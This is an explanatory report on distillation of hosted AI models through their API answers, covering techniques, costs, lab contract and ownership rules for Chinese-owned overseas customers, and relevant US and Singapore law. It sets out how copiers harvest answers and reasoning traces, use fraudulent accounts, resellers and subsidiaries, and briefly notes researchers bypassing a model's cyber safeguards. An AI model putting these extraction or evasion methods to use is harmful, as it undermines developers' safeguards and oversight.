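# Safeguards against model distillation when AI labs serve Chinese-owned customers outside China

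## How a model can be copied through its answers

Distillation means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies distil their own large models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. A company can also distil a competitor's model if it can send that model enough questions and keep the answers. US developers accuse Chinese rivals of doing this on a large scale.

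The leading US models run on servers controlled by their developers or cloud companies. Customers use them through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests and receive answers. Labs measure distillation campaigns by the number of exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. Customers could use the answers to train another model, which is why selling API access to, for example, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent has become contentious. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Google have supplied some such companies and point to safeguards against distillation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refuses to supply them and cites national security in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). How well the safeguards protect a model depends partly on what a copier can learn from an answer.

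### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities and uses those to pick the next token, which is all the reader sees.

A model's probabilities contain more information than its top answer alone. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which gave the technique its name, gives the example of an image classifier that correctly labels a picture of a BMW. The classifier also assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratios between such probabilities show how it generalises. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained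 in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. In a variant, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it learned about that digit only from the small probabilities the large network gave it on images of other digits. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the researchers corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3".

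Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to translation models. Write x for the text so far, V for the vocabulary, q(k|x) for the teacher's probability that the next token is k, and p(k|x) for the student's, which depends on the student's adjustable parameters θ. The classic distillation loss at that position is

$$L_{\text{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

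Training adjusts θ to make this number small, and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues added a refinement, the temperature T, which enters where the logits z become probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1, the distribution is the model's normal output. A higher T flattens it, so very small probabilities count more in the loss. The digit experiment used T = 20.

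A customer who receives only text cannot compute the classic loss, because q is missing. What remains is the teacher's written answer, a string of tokens ŷ₁ to ŷₙ, and the ordinary loss for training on any text, with x now standing for the request:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

This is the classic loss with all of the teacher's probability assigned to the token it picked. For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the teacher gives them 70%, 25% and 5%. One student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. Another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%, which puts the two less likely tokens in the wrong order. The classic loss (in natural logarithms) is 0.83 for the better student and 1.11 for the worse one. If the customer knows only that the teacher picked the 70% token, the loss is 0.69 for both, so training on that token doesn't favor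 either student.

A copier who sees only the teacher's text can partly make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more answers. A token that the teacher picks a quarter of the time will appear in about a quarter of repeated answers, and Kim and Rush note that the text-only loss, averaged over answers sampled from the teacher, equals the full loss over whole answers. Withholding the probabilities therefore forces a copier to buy more exchanges but does not prevent the copying. In Kim and Rush's tests, training on teacher-written text beat matching the teacher's word probabilities for English to German translation and did about as well for Thai to English. However, those tests used small translation models, and the researchers could search for the teacher's most probable translation, which an API customer cannot freely do.

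API customers usually receive only text. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this setting black-box distillation in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In white-box distillation, the student has access to the teacher's probabilities or internal states. Most frontier models do not expose their logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers cannot request token probabilities when reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores such requests, according to its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

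Even a customer who obtained the probabilities would have trouble using them in the classic loss, which sums over one vocabulary shared by teacher and student. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) describes that requirement as impractical with current language models. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that students of open teachers may turn out weaker than students of closed ones. Plain text from the best model available can therefore be more useful to a copier than a full set of probabilities from a middling one.

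### What a copier can do with the output

The simplest way to use a teacher model's answers is to train a student model to imitate them. The copier gathers requests, records the teacher's answers and trains the student on the pairs with the text-only loss, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The student learns both content and style, though not always in useful proportions. Chi and colleagues found that a student trained this way on GPT-5's answers reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than a student trained by their own method, but scored lower on answer quality.

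A copier can also imitate reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which adds very few terms to the loss, while the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens that each add a term. The steps may also apply to other problems. Customers do not always see this text. Anthropic offers a summary of Claude's reasoning through its own API and returns none of the reasoning through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Anthropic nonetheless reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI tried to obtain Claude's reasoning in written form.

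Grading works differently, because here the student learns from its own writing. The student answers a request, the teacher scores the answer against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

where y is an answer the student wrote to request x and r is the teacher's score. The advantage is that the student practises in the conditions it will later work in. A model that has only ever continued the teacher's sentences can go astray once it has to continue its own, a problem researchers call exposure bias. The teacher's contribution may be no longer than a number, so this traffic need not look anything like the bulk collection of essays or code. Anthropic lists grading of this kind among DeepSeek's uses of Claude.

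Copiers could still use reinforcement learning if a lab refused all grading requests. Chi and colleagues trained a separate model to distinguish GPT-5's answers from the student's and used that model's scores as the reward, so they needed only ordinary answers from GPT-5. Anthropic adds that some copiers want the teacher to write tens of thousands of practice tasks, which they then use to train the student by reinforcement learning.

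### Ordinary practice and disputed practice

Hinton and colleagues were concerned that a model big enough to learn well may be too slow and expensive to serve to many users. Kim and Rush's best student model ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in translation quality, and their student models could run on a smartphone. Frontier labs now routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic acknowledges in the same statement where it condemns its rivals. This is uncontroversial because the same company owns and has paid for both models.

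Unauthorised distillation, which the teacher's owner forbids, uses the same mathematics as authorised distillation. Labs and government agencies also call it illicit, adversarial or malicious. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint advisory in September 2026 that called distillation legitimate and useful in research, but the Chinese companies' use of it malicious.

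Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that US labs spend billions on computing power for training and try to earn it back through subscriptions and API fees. A competitor that copies a model and gives it away undercuts them. On security, Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese labs close a gap that US export controls on advanced chips are supposed to keep open, and that a copied model is unlikely to retain the original's safeguards against, for instance, help with biological weapons.

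Some safeguards sit outside the model, so a student model trained on its answers does not inherit them. For example, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the service passes many flagged questions on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A student trained on Claude's text would lack this safeguard. However, the copier would also be collecting the weaker models' answers to those questions, so the student may learn less in the areas that cause most concern.

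Just Security also discusses the charge that US labs are hypocritical to object to distillation, because they trained their own models on data scraped from the internet, often without permission. This weakens complaints based on ownership alone, but not the security arguments, which depend on how much capability passes from teacher to student. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure this for any given distillation campaign.

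### Routes to a hosted model, and who takes them

A customer can get access to a model directly from the lab, through a cloud provider or through a reseller. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude Fable 5.2 on its own platform and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. When a customer uses a cloud provider, that provider may know more about the customer than the lab does. A reseller passes its users' requests to the model through its own accounts, so many people's traffic can arrive under one name. Some resellers operate openly, while others are unauthorised, and US agencies call the unauthorised ones "transfer stations". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to the agencies, Chinese developers used routes including transfer stations, direct APIs, cloud providers and third-party aggregators.

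A Chinese group can get access to a model through an overseas subsidiary. It sets up or buys a company in a supported region (a country or territory where the lab allows its models to be used), and that company opens an account in its own name, either directly with the lab or through a cloud provider. The group can do all of this openly. The lab can see from its account records which questions the subsidiary asked and which answers it received, but not whether the subsidiary kept those answers or passed them to a model-building team at the parent company.

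Public argument about "Chinese access" tends to mix up three groups. Users in China are defined by location, so they include a French engineer on assignment in Shanghai, and the obvious tool is a block on Chinese internet addresses. Chinese-linked customers are companies outside mainland China that a Chinese company owns or controls. Their location may be acceptable, so to exclude them a lab needs an ownership rule, which decides access by who owns the customer, wherever the customer is registered. People who deceive the provider with false identities may live anywhere and work for anyone, and identity checks are the natural response.

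One person can belong to more than one group, such as an employee of a Beijing lab working through a fake account. But evidence about one group does not easily apply to another. The roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report were fraudulent, so they are good evidence about people who hide their identity, but much less so about a subsidiary that signs a contract under its own name. Such a subsidiary has more to lose if the lab catches it copying the model, but it may also attract less suspicion.

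### What a million exchanges would cost

Price is not much of a barrier on any of these routes. As an illustration, one million exchanges, each with a 1,000-token request and a 1,500-token answer, would total 1 billion input tokens and 1.5 billion output tokens. These lengths are within the limits Chi and colleagues set when they trained on 200,000 of GPT-5's answers (2,048 tokens for the request and 1,536 for the answer). Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so the exchanges would cost $68,000 ($8,000 for input and $60,000 for output).

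The table gives the same calculation for other models, using prices from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's general price list of September 2026 and Google Cloud's list for December 2026. OpenAI halves the price of requests that can wait. Anthropic's documentation from October 2025 lists the same discount, and Google Cloud has a tier at half its standard rate.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One million exchanges | At half price |
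|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $85,000 | $42,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $68,000 | $34,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $34,000 | $17,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $850 | $425 |

These figures leave out the model's reasoning, which can be much longer than the answer. Google Cloud bills reasoning as output, so 10,000 tokens of it per exchange would add $200,000 to the standard Gemini 4 Carbon figure. Time is not a major obstacle either, because OpenAI's highest published usage tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 15,000 requests a minute, enough for a million exchanges in 67 minutes.

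The number of exchanges a copier needs depends on the skill it wants to copy. The three campaigns in Anthropic's report ranged from about 150,000 exchanges to more than 13 million. At the length assumed here, 13 million exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $884,000 at the standard rate. The largest campaign targeted coding by AI agents, where a single request can include a long history of earlier steps, so a real bill for that kind of work could be several times higher. Even then, it would be small compared with the billions that US labs spend on training.

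## What the contracts and access rules say

Anyone trying to copy a model can easily afford the necessary queries, so a lab that sells to an overseas company relies first on its contract. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all forbid customers to train competing models on outputs from the labs' models. OpenAI and Google restrict access based on where a company uses the service, while Anthropic also considers who owns the company.

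### What customers promise

The wording changes from version to version, so each clause needs a date. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms of service, dates OpenAI's current Services Agreement, the contract for business customers, to January 1, 2026. The table takes OpenAI's clauses from the May 2025 version. The ban on competing models dates back to OpenAI's earlier *Business terms* and is evidently still in force, since The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI suspended some customers in mid-2026 over suspected distillation.

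Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* cover developers who buy Gemini models directly. The table uses a 2025 version. A later edit, which ConductAtlas (2026) recorded on June 23, 2026, changed only a passage about product features. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* on its website in November 2026 was undated, but ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* lists June 17, 2025 as their effective date.

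| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models | No using output "to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI | No using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services" | No access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
| Extraction | No extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services" | No attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" | No attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" |
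| Resale | No reselling or leasing an account, no trading in API keys | No using Gemini "to power another application programming interface" (2024 version only) | No resale "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" |
| Place of use | Listed countries only | "Within an available region" | Listed countries only |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on competing models cover slightly different conduct. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, keeps the answers, and two years later trains a chatbot on them and sells it to other shops. OpenAI's ban plainly covers this, because it restricts what customers do with the output, whenever they do it. Anthropic's ban restricts the purpose for which customers use the service, and the shop wasn't trying to build a competing model when it answered the emails. Anthropic could still argue that the shop had duplicated the service.

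Not every model trained on output counts as a competing one. OpenAI's older *Business terms* let customers train models that sort or classify data, as long as they kept those models to themselves, and use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The May 2025 agreement still has a "Permitted Exception". The older wording would have allowed a shipping company to train a small model to sort its invoices. A Chinese technology group that sells its own general-purpose chatbot would find it much harder to argue that a model trained on GPT's answers does not compete with OpenAI.

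No clause in the table sets a threshold for how many answers a customer can collect before it counts as distillation. A customer may send a million ordinary requests and store every answer, and it owns those answers under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Training a competing model on them breaches the terms, but the lab can't see that training.

A lab can check some of the other promises from its own records. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers must give accurate account information, may not share log-ins between users and may not get around usage limits. A group that spreads its requests over hundreds of accounts under false names breaks these rules even if it never trains a model. A lab therefore doesn't have to prove how the answers were used before it acts against the large campaigns with fraudulent accounts. These rules give it no grounds to act against a subsidiary that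 uses one account under its own name and stays within its limits.

Resale rules matter because a reseller hides the real user from the lab. Google's Gemini terms of May 2024 allowed customers to use the model only directly or within a service they offered to end users, but the use restrictions in the 2025 version omit that limit. By contrast, OpenAI has since November 20, 2026 required third-party services to get its approval before they give users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

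### Location rules and the ownership rule

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists where customers may use the API. The list includes Singapore and Taiwan but not mainland China or Hong Kong. Customers who use the service, or offer it to others, outside the listed places risk losing their accounts. OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated November 13, 2026) tie the list into the contract by requiring customers to use the API in line with OpenAI's documentation. The terms contain no rule about who owns the customer.

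For some years OpenAI enforced its list of supported countries loosely, and developers in China could often reach the API even though China was not on the list. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported places. The block was based on where requests came from, so a Chinese company's office in Singapore could still buy access.

OpenAI defended this approach in a statement to the Financial Times, quoted by The Next Web: "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It said it serves some companies with Chinese owners, but only where it can apply its safeguards and monitor for misuse. This condition leaves OpenAI free to turn down a particular company. Google told the newspaper that its AI tools are available in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation, but conceded that a border does little to stop a determined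 user.

For Chinese companies, the two location rules differ most in Hong Kong, where Google has been loosening its limits. Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that Google announced in March 2026 that everyone in the city could use the Gemini web app. Until then, people had reached it through workarounds or subscriptions to Google's office software.

Anthropic also relied on a location rule until September 2025, when it added a restriction based on ownership. Like OpenAI's list, an April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes Singapore and Taiwan but leaves out China and Hong Kong. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, Anthropic complained that Chinese groups were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. It then barred organisations, wherever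 they operate, if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not sell.

Under the announcement, the ban includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. The word "includes" makes majority ownership an example of control rather than its definition, so Anthropic could still refuse a company in which a Chinese group holds exactly half the shares if the group controlled it in some other way. The test depends on where the parent is headquartered, so a group based in Beijing can't avoid the ban by registering its holding company on a Caribbean island.

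Indirect ownership is harder to count. If a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, multiplying the stakes gives the group 36% of the firm, which is below the threshold. But the group still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement has no formula for such chains, though its broader wording about control would probably exclude the firm.

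Under this rule, companies from places missing from Anthropic's list of supported places can neither be customers nor own one. A Singapore firm with a majority owner in Hong Kong is ineligible. Read literally, the rule also excludes a firm with a majority owner in Ethiopia, which is on OpenAI's list but not on Anthropic's, although nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic was worried about Ethiopia.

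In November 2026, Russian news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year. A revised Usage Policy did take effect on November 12, but Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes the rule as covering overseas companies controlled from unsupported areas, but gives no percentage. None of these accounts suggests that Anthropic has changed the 50% ownership threshold.

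Anthropic restricts access by ownership because, it argues, Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever its subsidiary is located and whatever its staff would prefer. If Anthropic is right, a subsidiary's promise offers little protection, because the Chinese government could order the parent to break it. Anthropic lists distillation among the risks, alongside military and intelligence uses. OpenAI's position assumes instead that it can catch misuse by monitoring what customers do.

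Ownership is also a rough proxy for what Anthropic wants to prevent. The rule excludes a Chinese-owned restaurant chain in Singapore that wants help with its menus, but not a wholly Singaporean-owned firm that collects Claude's answers and sells them to a lab in Beijing. Only the ban on helping others train competing models covers that firm, and Anthropic would have to find out about the sale to enforce it.

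### A Singapore subsidiary under each lab's rules

Straits Parcel, an imaginary company with its office in Singapore, wants a chatbot to help customers track deliveries. A logistics group headquartered in Shenzhen owns 70% of it, and local investors own the rest.

Straits Parcel may buy from OpenAI unless OpenAI specifically objects to it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI will block customers who use payment methods from outside its listed countries, so Straits Parcel would risk being blocked if it paid with its parent company's Chinese credit card. Engineers at the Shenzhen headquarters may not log in to the account. Staff at a sister company in Jakarta could, because Indonesia is on the list and the May 2025 agreement allows affiliates to share an account. Straits Parcel would then be liable for whatever the sister company did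 with it.

Google will also sell to Straits Parcel in Singapore. If the company moved its office to Hong Kong, it could stay within Google's stated markets but would lose its right to use OpenAI's API.

Anthropic will refuse Straits Parcel, since the Shenzhen group's 70% stake is well over the threshold. If the group cut its stake to 45% but kept the right to appoint most of the directors, the company would no longer fit the 50% example but would still be under Chinese control, so the answer should be the same. If the group sold all its shares to Singaporean investors, the company would become eligible, even if the group remained its biggest client.

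Suppose Straits Parcel, as an OpenAI customer, sends a year of chatbot transcripts to Shenzhen. It owns the answers, and sending them doesn't break the location rule, which concerns where people use the service. If its parent then trains a commercial chatbot on them, OpenAI may have no contract with the company that did the training, only with the subsidiary. Anthropic's terms address this by forbidding customers to "support any third party's attempt" at building a competing model. The restrictions in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contain no such wording. OpenAI would have to argue that handing over answers for that purpose counts as using them to develop a competing model, which seems a reasonable reading but is less certain than an explicit ban.

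### Buying through a cloud provider

Anthropic's restrictions also apply to customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider. Anthropic wrote separate commercial terms for Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon service that hosts models from several developers. An older copy of those terms repeats the ban on training competing models and limits use to "the countries and regions Anthropic currently supports". That regional limit alone would not exclude Straits Parcel, which is in Singapore.

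Anthropic's ownership rule excludes Chinese-controlled companies even if they are not direct customers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* (2025). Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) describes the November 2026 restrictions as also covering Russian-controlled organisations on cloud platforms. Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) explains that the revised Usage Policy also applies to customers who get Claude from cloud providers and resellers, and to the people who use products built on it.

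The written ownership rules are therefore the same whichever route a customer takes, but Anthropic depends on the cloud provider to check who owns a customer or to share what it knows. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) describes Chinese companies that reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries on clouds including Microsoft's Azure. According to the article, this access and similar workarounds broke Anthropic's terms but no US or Chinese law.

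Google has a simpler task with Gemini because it owns both the model and the cloud that serves it. Customers who pay through a reseller are still parties to OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, so its ban on competing models binds them too.

### What a lab may do about a suspected breach

A lab must be able to inspect its customers' traffic to notice a breach. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allows it to use requests and answers to enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but not to improve its models without the customer's consent. Anthropic's terms treat this material as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use it to exercise its rights under the contract, which presumably include enforcing the restrictions, but may not train models on it.

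Anthropic's customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including who they are and how they use the service. EconoTimes reports that an identity check can follow if someone uses Claude from an unsupported area or resells access without permission. But these terms give Anthropic no right to inspect a customer's computers or training data. If Anthropic asks a company like Straits Parcel what it did with last year's answers, it receives only what the company chooses to disclose. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement provides for audit reports, but these cover OpenAI's own security, and customers may ask to see them.

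The labs need different amounts of evidence before they can suspend a customer:

- Google may stop providing its service while it is still "investigating suspected misconduct", according to the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces.
- Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer is breaking the rules on use, region or competing models. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses.
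- OpenAI could suspend a customer under the May 2025 agreement if the customer "violates the Agreement or OpenAI Policies", with no mention of suspicion. It had to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but could act without notice where that was reasonably necessary.

Labs usually see suspicious patterns rather than proof of distillation, so a lab that is allowed to act on suspicion can stop answering sooner. But it can also cut off innocent customers whose traffic looks similar, such as a company that tests its own product with thousands of near-identical requests.

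Anthropic can also end a contract altogether, for any reason, with 30 days' notice, so it can drop a customer it distrusts without proving a breach. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, either side could terminate if the other failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days, went out of business or became insolvent. The agreement had no clause letting OpenAI terminate without cause. It allowed OpenAI to keep abusive content after cutting a customer off, and to share information about it where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. That would help if the same group then turned to another lab.

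Cutting off access does not take back the answers a copier already has. For those, the lab would have to claim damages. Anthropic's contract rules out compensation for lost profits and limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. The exceptions concern claims by third parties. A customer that spent $68,000 on a million exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2, and bought nothing else that year, would owe Anthropic at most another $68,000 for training a rival model on them.

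OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is much harsher on this point. It allows OpenAI to claim lost profits from customers who break the restrictions on use, and it lifts the cap on total liability for wilful misconduct, which would surely include deliberate distillation. A large Chinese group with assets abroad would have reason to worry if OpenAI could prove its case and a tribunal would enforce the clause.

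Anthropic's arbitration clause still allows it to seek a court order to stop the conduct. Otherwise, a dispute with a customer in Singapore would go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, under California law.

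## What the law adds to the contracts

A lab can quickly suspend a customer like Straits Parcel, the imaginary Singapore subsidiary, but it needs a court or a government to recover money or to act against a parent company that trained on the model's answers. It could sue for breach of contract, copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets, computer misuse or fraud, but as of early December 2026 no US lab appears to have sued a Chinese developer over distillation. In June 2026, a US export order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, but the government withdrew it after 18 days. Selling model access to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore still appears to be legal.

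### Breach of contract

Under California law, which governs Anthropic's contract, a lab must prove that a contract existed, that the lab met its obligations, that the customer broke the contract and that the breach caused a loss. The first two are easy to prove if a subsidiary signed under its own name. The breach is harder because the training happens on someone else's computers. A lab could point to similarities between the two models' answers, but these can have innocent causes, such as AI-written text on web pages that both developers used.

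The customer could also argue that the ban on competing models is void. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from doing lawful business. But in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges must weigh the harm to competition against the benefits when the restraint is between businesses. A no-distillation clause would probably pass this test, because the customer can still build a rival model from other data.

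Copyright law may be a more serious threat to the clause. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped and sold its users' public posts. He reasoned that X was using its terms to control copying of material it didn't own, which is a matter for federal copyright law. A distiller could make the same argument against a lab, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of the answers. The lab would reply that its customers pay for access and accept the terms first, whereas X's posts were public.

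A lawsuit between two US companies shows how such cases can depend on the contract's wording. Fastcase, which licensed legal data to the AI company Alexi, accused it of breaking the licence. According to the law firm Proskauer, Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its AI product. Fastcase ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and trade-secret theft, among other things. The labs' bans leave less room for this kind of dispute because they explicitly mention competing models.

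If a lab wins in arbitration, it can collect much more easily from a subsidiary in Singapore than from a developer in China. Singapore, China and the United States all belong to the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. A lab with an award from San Francisco could try to collect from Straits Parcel's bank account, and Singapore's courts can freeze assets while a foreign arbitration is under way. China's courts enforce foreign awards too, but the developer that did the training may never have signed the contract, in which case the lab would have no award against it.

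The lab could sue the parent for inducing its subsidiary to break the contract, but it would have to prove that the parent knew about the ban. It could then seize the parent's shares in Straits Parcel only if it had a judgment from Singapore's courts or one that they recognise.

### Copyright and trade secrets

To win a copyright case, a lab must own a copyright in what the distiller copied. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by an AI system. A customer who rewrites a model's answer may own a copyright in the changes, but the lab doesn't. Labs can own copyright in their software, but a distiller doesn't copy it. A copyright claim is therefore weak against both a subsidiary and a Chinese developer.

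Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 might even help the subsidiary. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational data analysis, including for profit, and voids contract terms that forbid this. But the exception applies only to works protected by copyright, so a distiller relying on it would first have to argue that copyright protects the model's answers.

Trade-secret law doesn't require an author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the lab must show that the information is valuable because it is secret, that the lab took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the other side got it by improper means, such as lying. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) should qualify, but a distiller never sees them. It sees the model's answers, which are hard to call secret because the lab sells them to anyone who pays. The Act also expressly allows reverse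 engineering.

The lab's best argument may be that a million answers reveal something no single answer does. A federal appeals court accepted a similar idea in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Anyone could look up an insurance quote on Compulife's website, but the court held that taking millions of quotes could still be misappropriation of the secret database behind them. A language model is not a table of stored quotes, though, and according to Just Security, whether outputs extracted on a large scale count as trade secrets is a novel question. A lab would have a stronger case for reasoning traces it deliberately hides than for ordinary answers.

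A Singapore subsidiary is again easier to sue, because the lab can find it and bring a claim for breach of confidence locally. But a subsidiary that received only ordinary answers through its own account has a good defence.

### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the user is allowed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the second rule when they misuse information they were entitled to obtain. Straits Parcel could therefore pass on answers in breach of its contract without breaking this law.

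A banned customer that comes back under false names faces greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Just Security considers that Act a more direct fit than trade-secret law for the campaigns that used fraudulent accounts, but expects criminal charges against people in China to be hard to enforce. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act covers people who were in Singapore at the time, even if the computer was elsewhere, so staff there face a greater risk than people in China.

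In a fraud claim, the lab must show that the customer knowingly made a false statement to get the lab to act, that the lab reasonably relied on it, and that the lab suffered a loss as a result. False names and false statements about ownership fit these requirements well. If the customer gave its real name and owner, the lab would have to prove that the customer already intended to break the ban when it signed.

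A fraud claim could also recover more money for Anthropic, whose contract limits a customer's liability to a year's fees. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful wrongs that go beyond a breach of contract. A company that lied about its Chinese parent to buy Claude might owe much more than the fees it paid. Anthropic would find it harder to connect a false account to whoever used Claude's answers, particularly if a reseller created the account.

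The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that computer-misuse and trade-secret law can counter industrial-scale copying by state-affiliated actors. Labs have so far preferred to ban accounts, make public accusations and inform the government. OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Labs may be avoiding lawsuits because they could be forced to reveal how they detect copying, and because they would be attacking a rival for training on their text while defending their own use of other people's. No court has yet decided whether a no-distillation clause is enforceable against a Chinese developer.

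### The export order of June 2026

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that US rules blocked direct access to a few frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department restricted the Anthropic models through an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter of June 12 required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

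The concern was cyberattacks rather than distillation. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, researchers had bypassed the safeguards on the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On June 26 a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The Next Web's description therefore seems to have been out of date for Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 may have been subject to a voluntary arrangement. Mayer Brown mentions that another, unnamed developer released new models to a small group of partners first at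 the government's request.

Commerce may not have had the power to issue the June 12 letter. The department relied on a statute about emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet its order covered the whole world. It also treated answers sent through an API as exports, although in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 it had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

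An earlier rule would not have stopped distillation either, because it covered model weights and a distiller needs only a model's answers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

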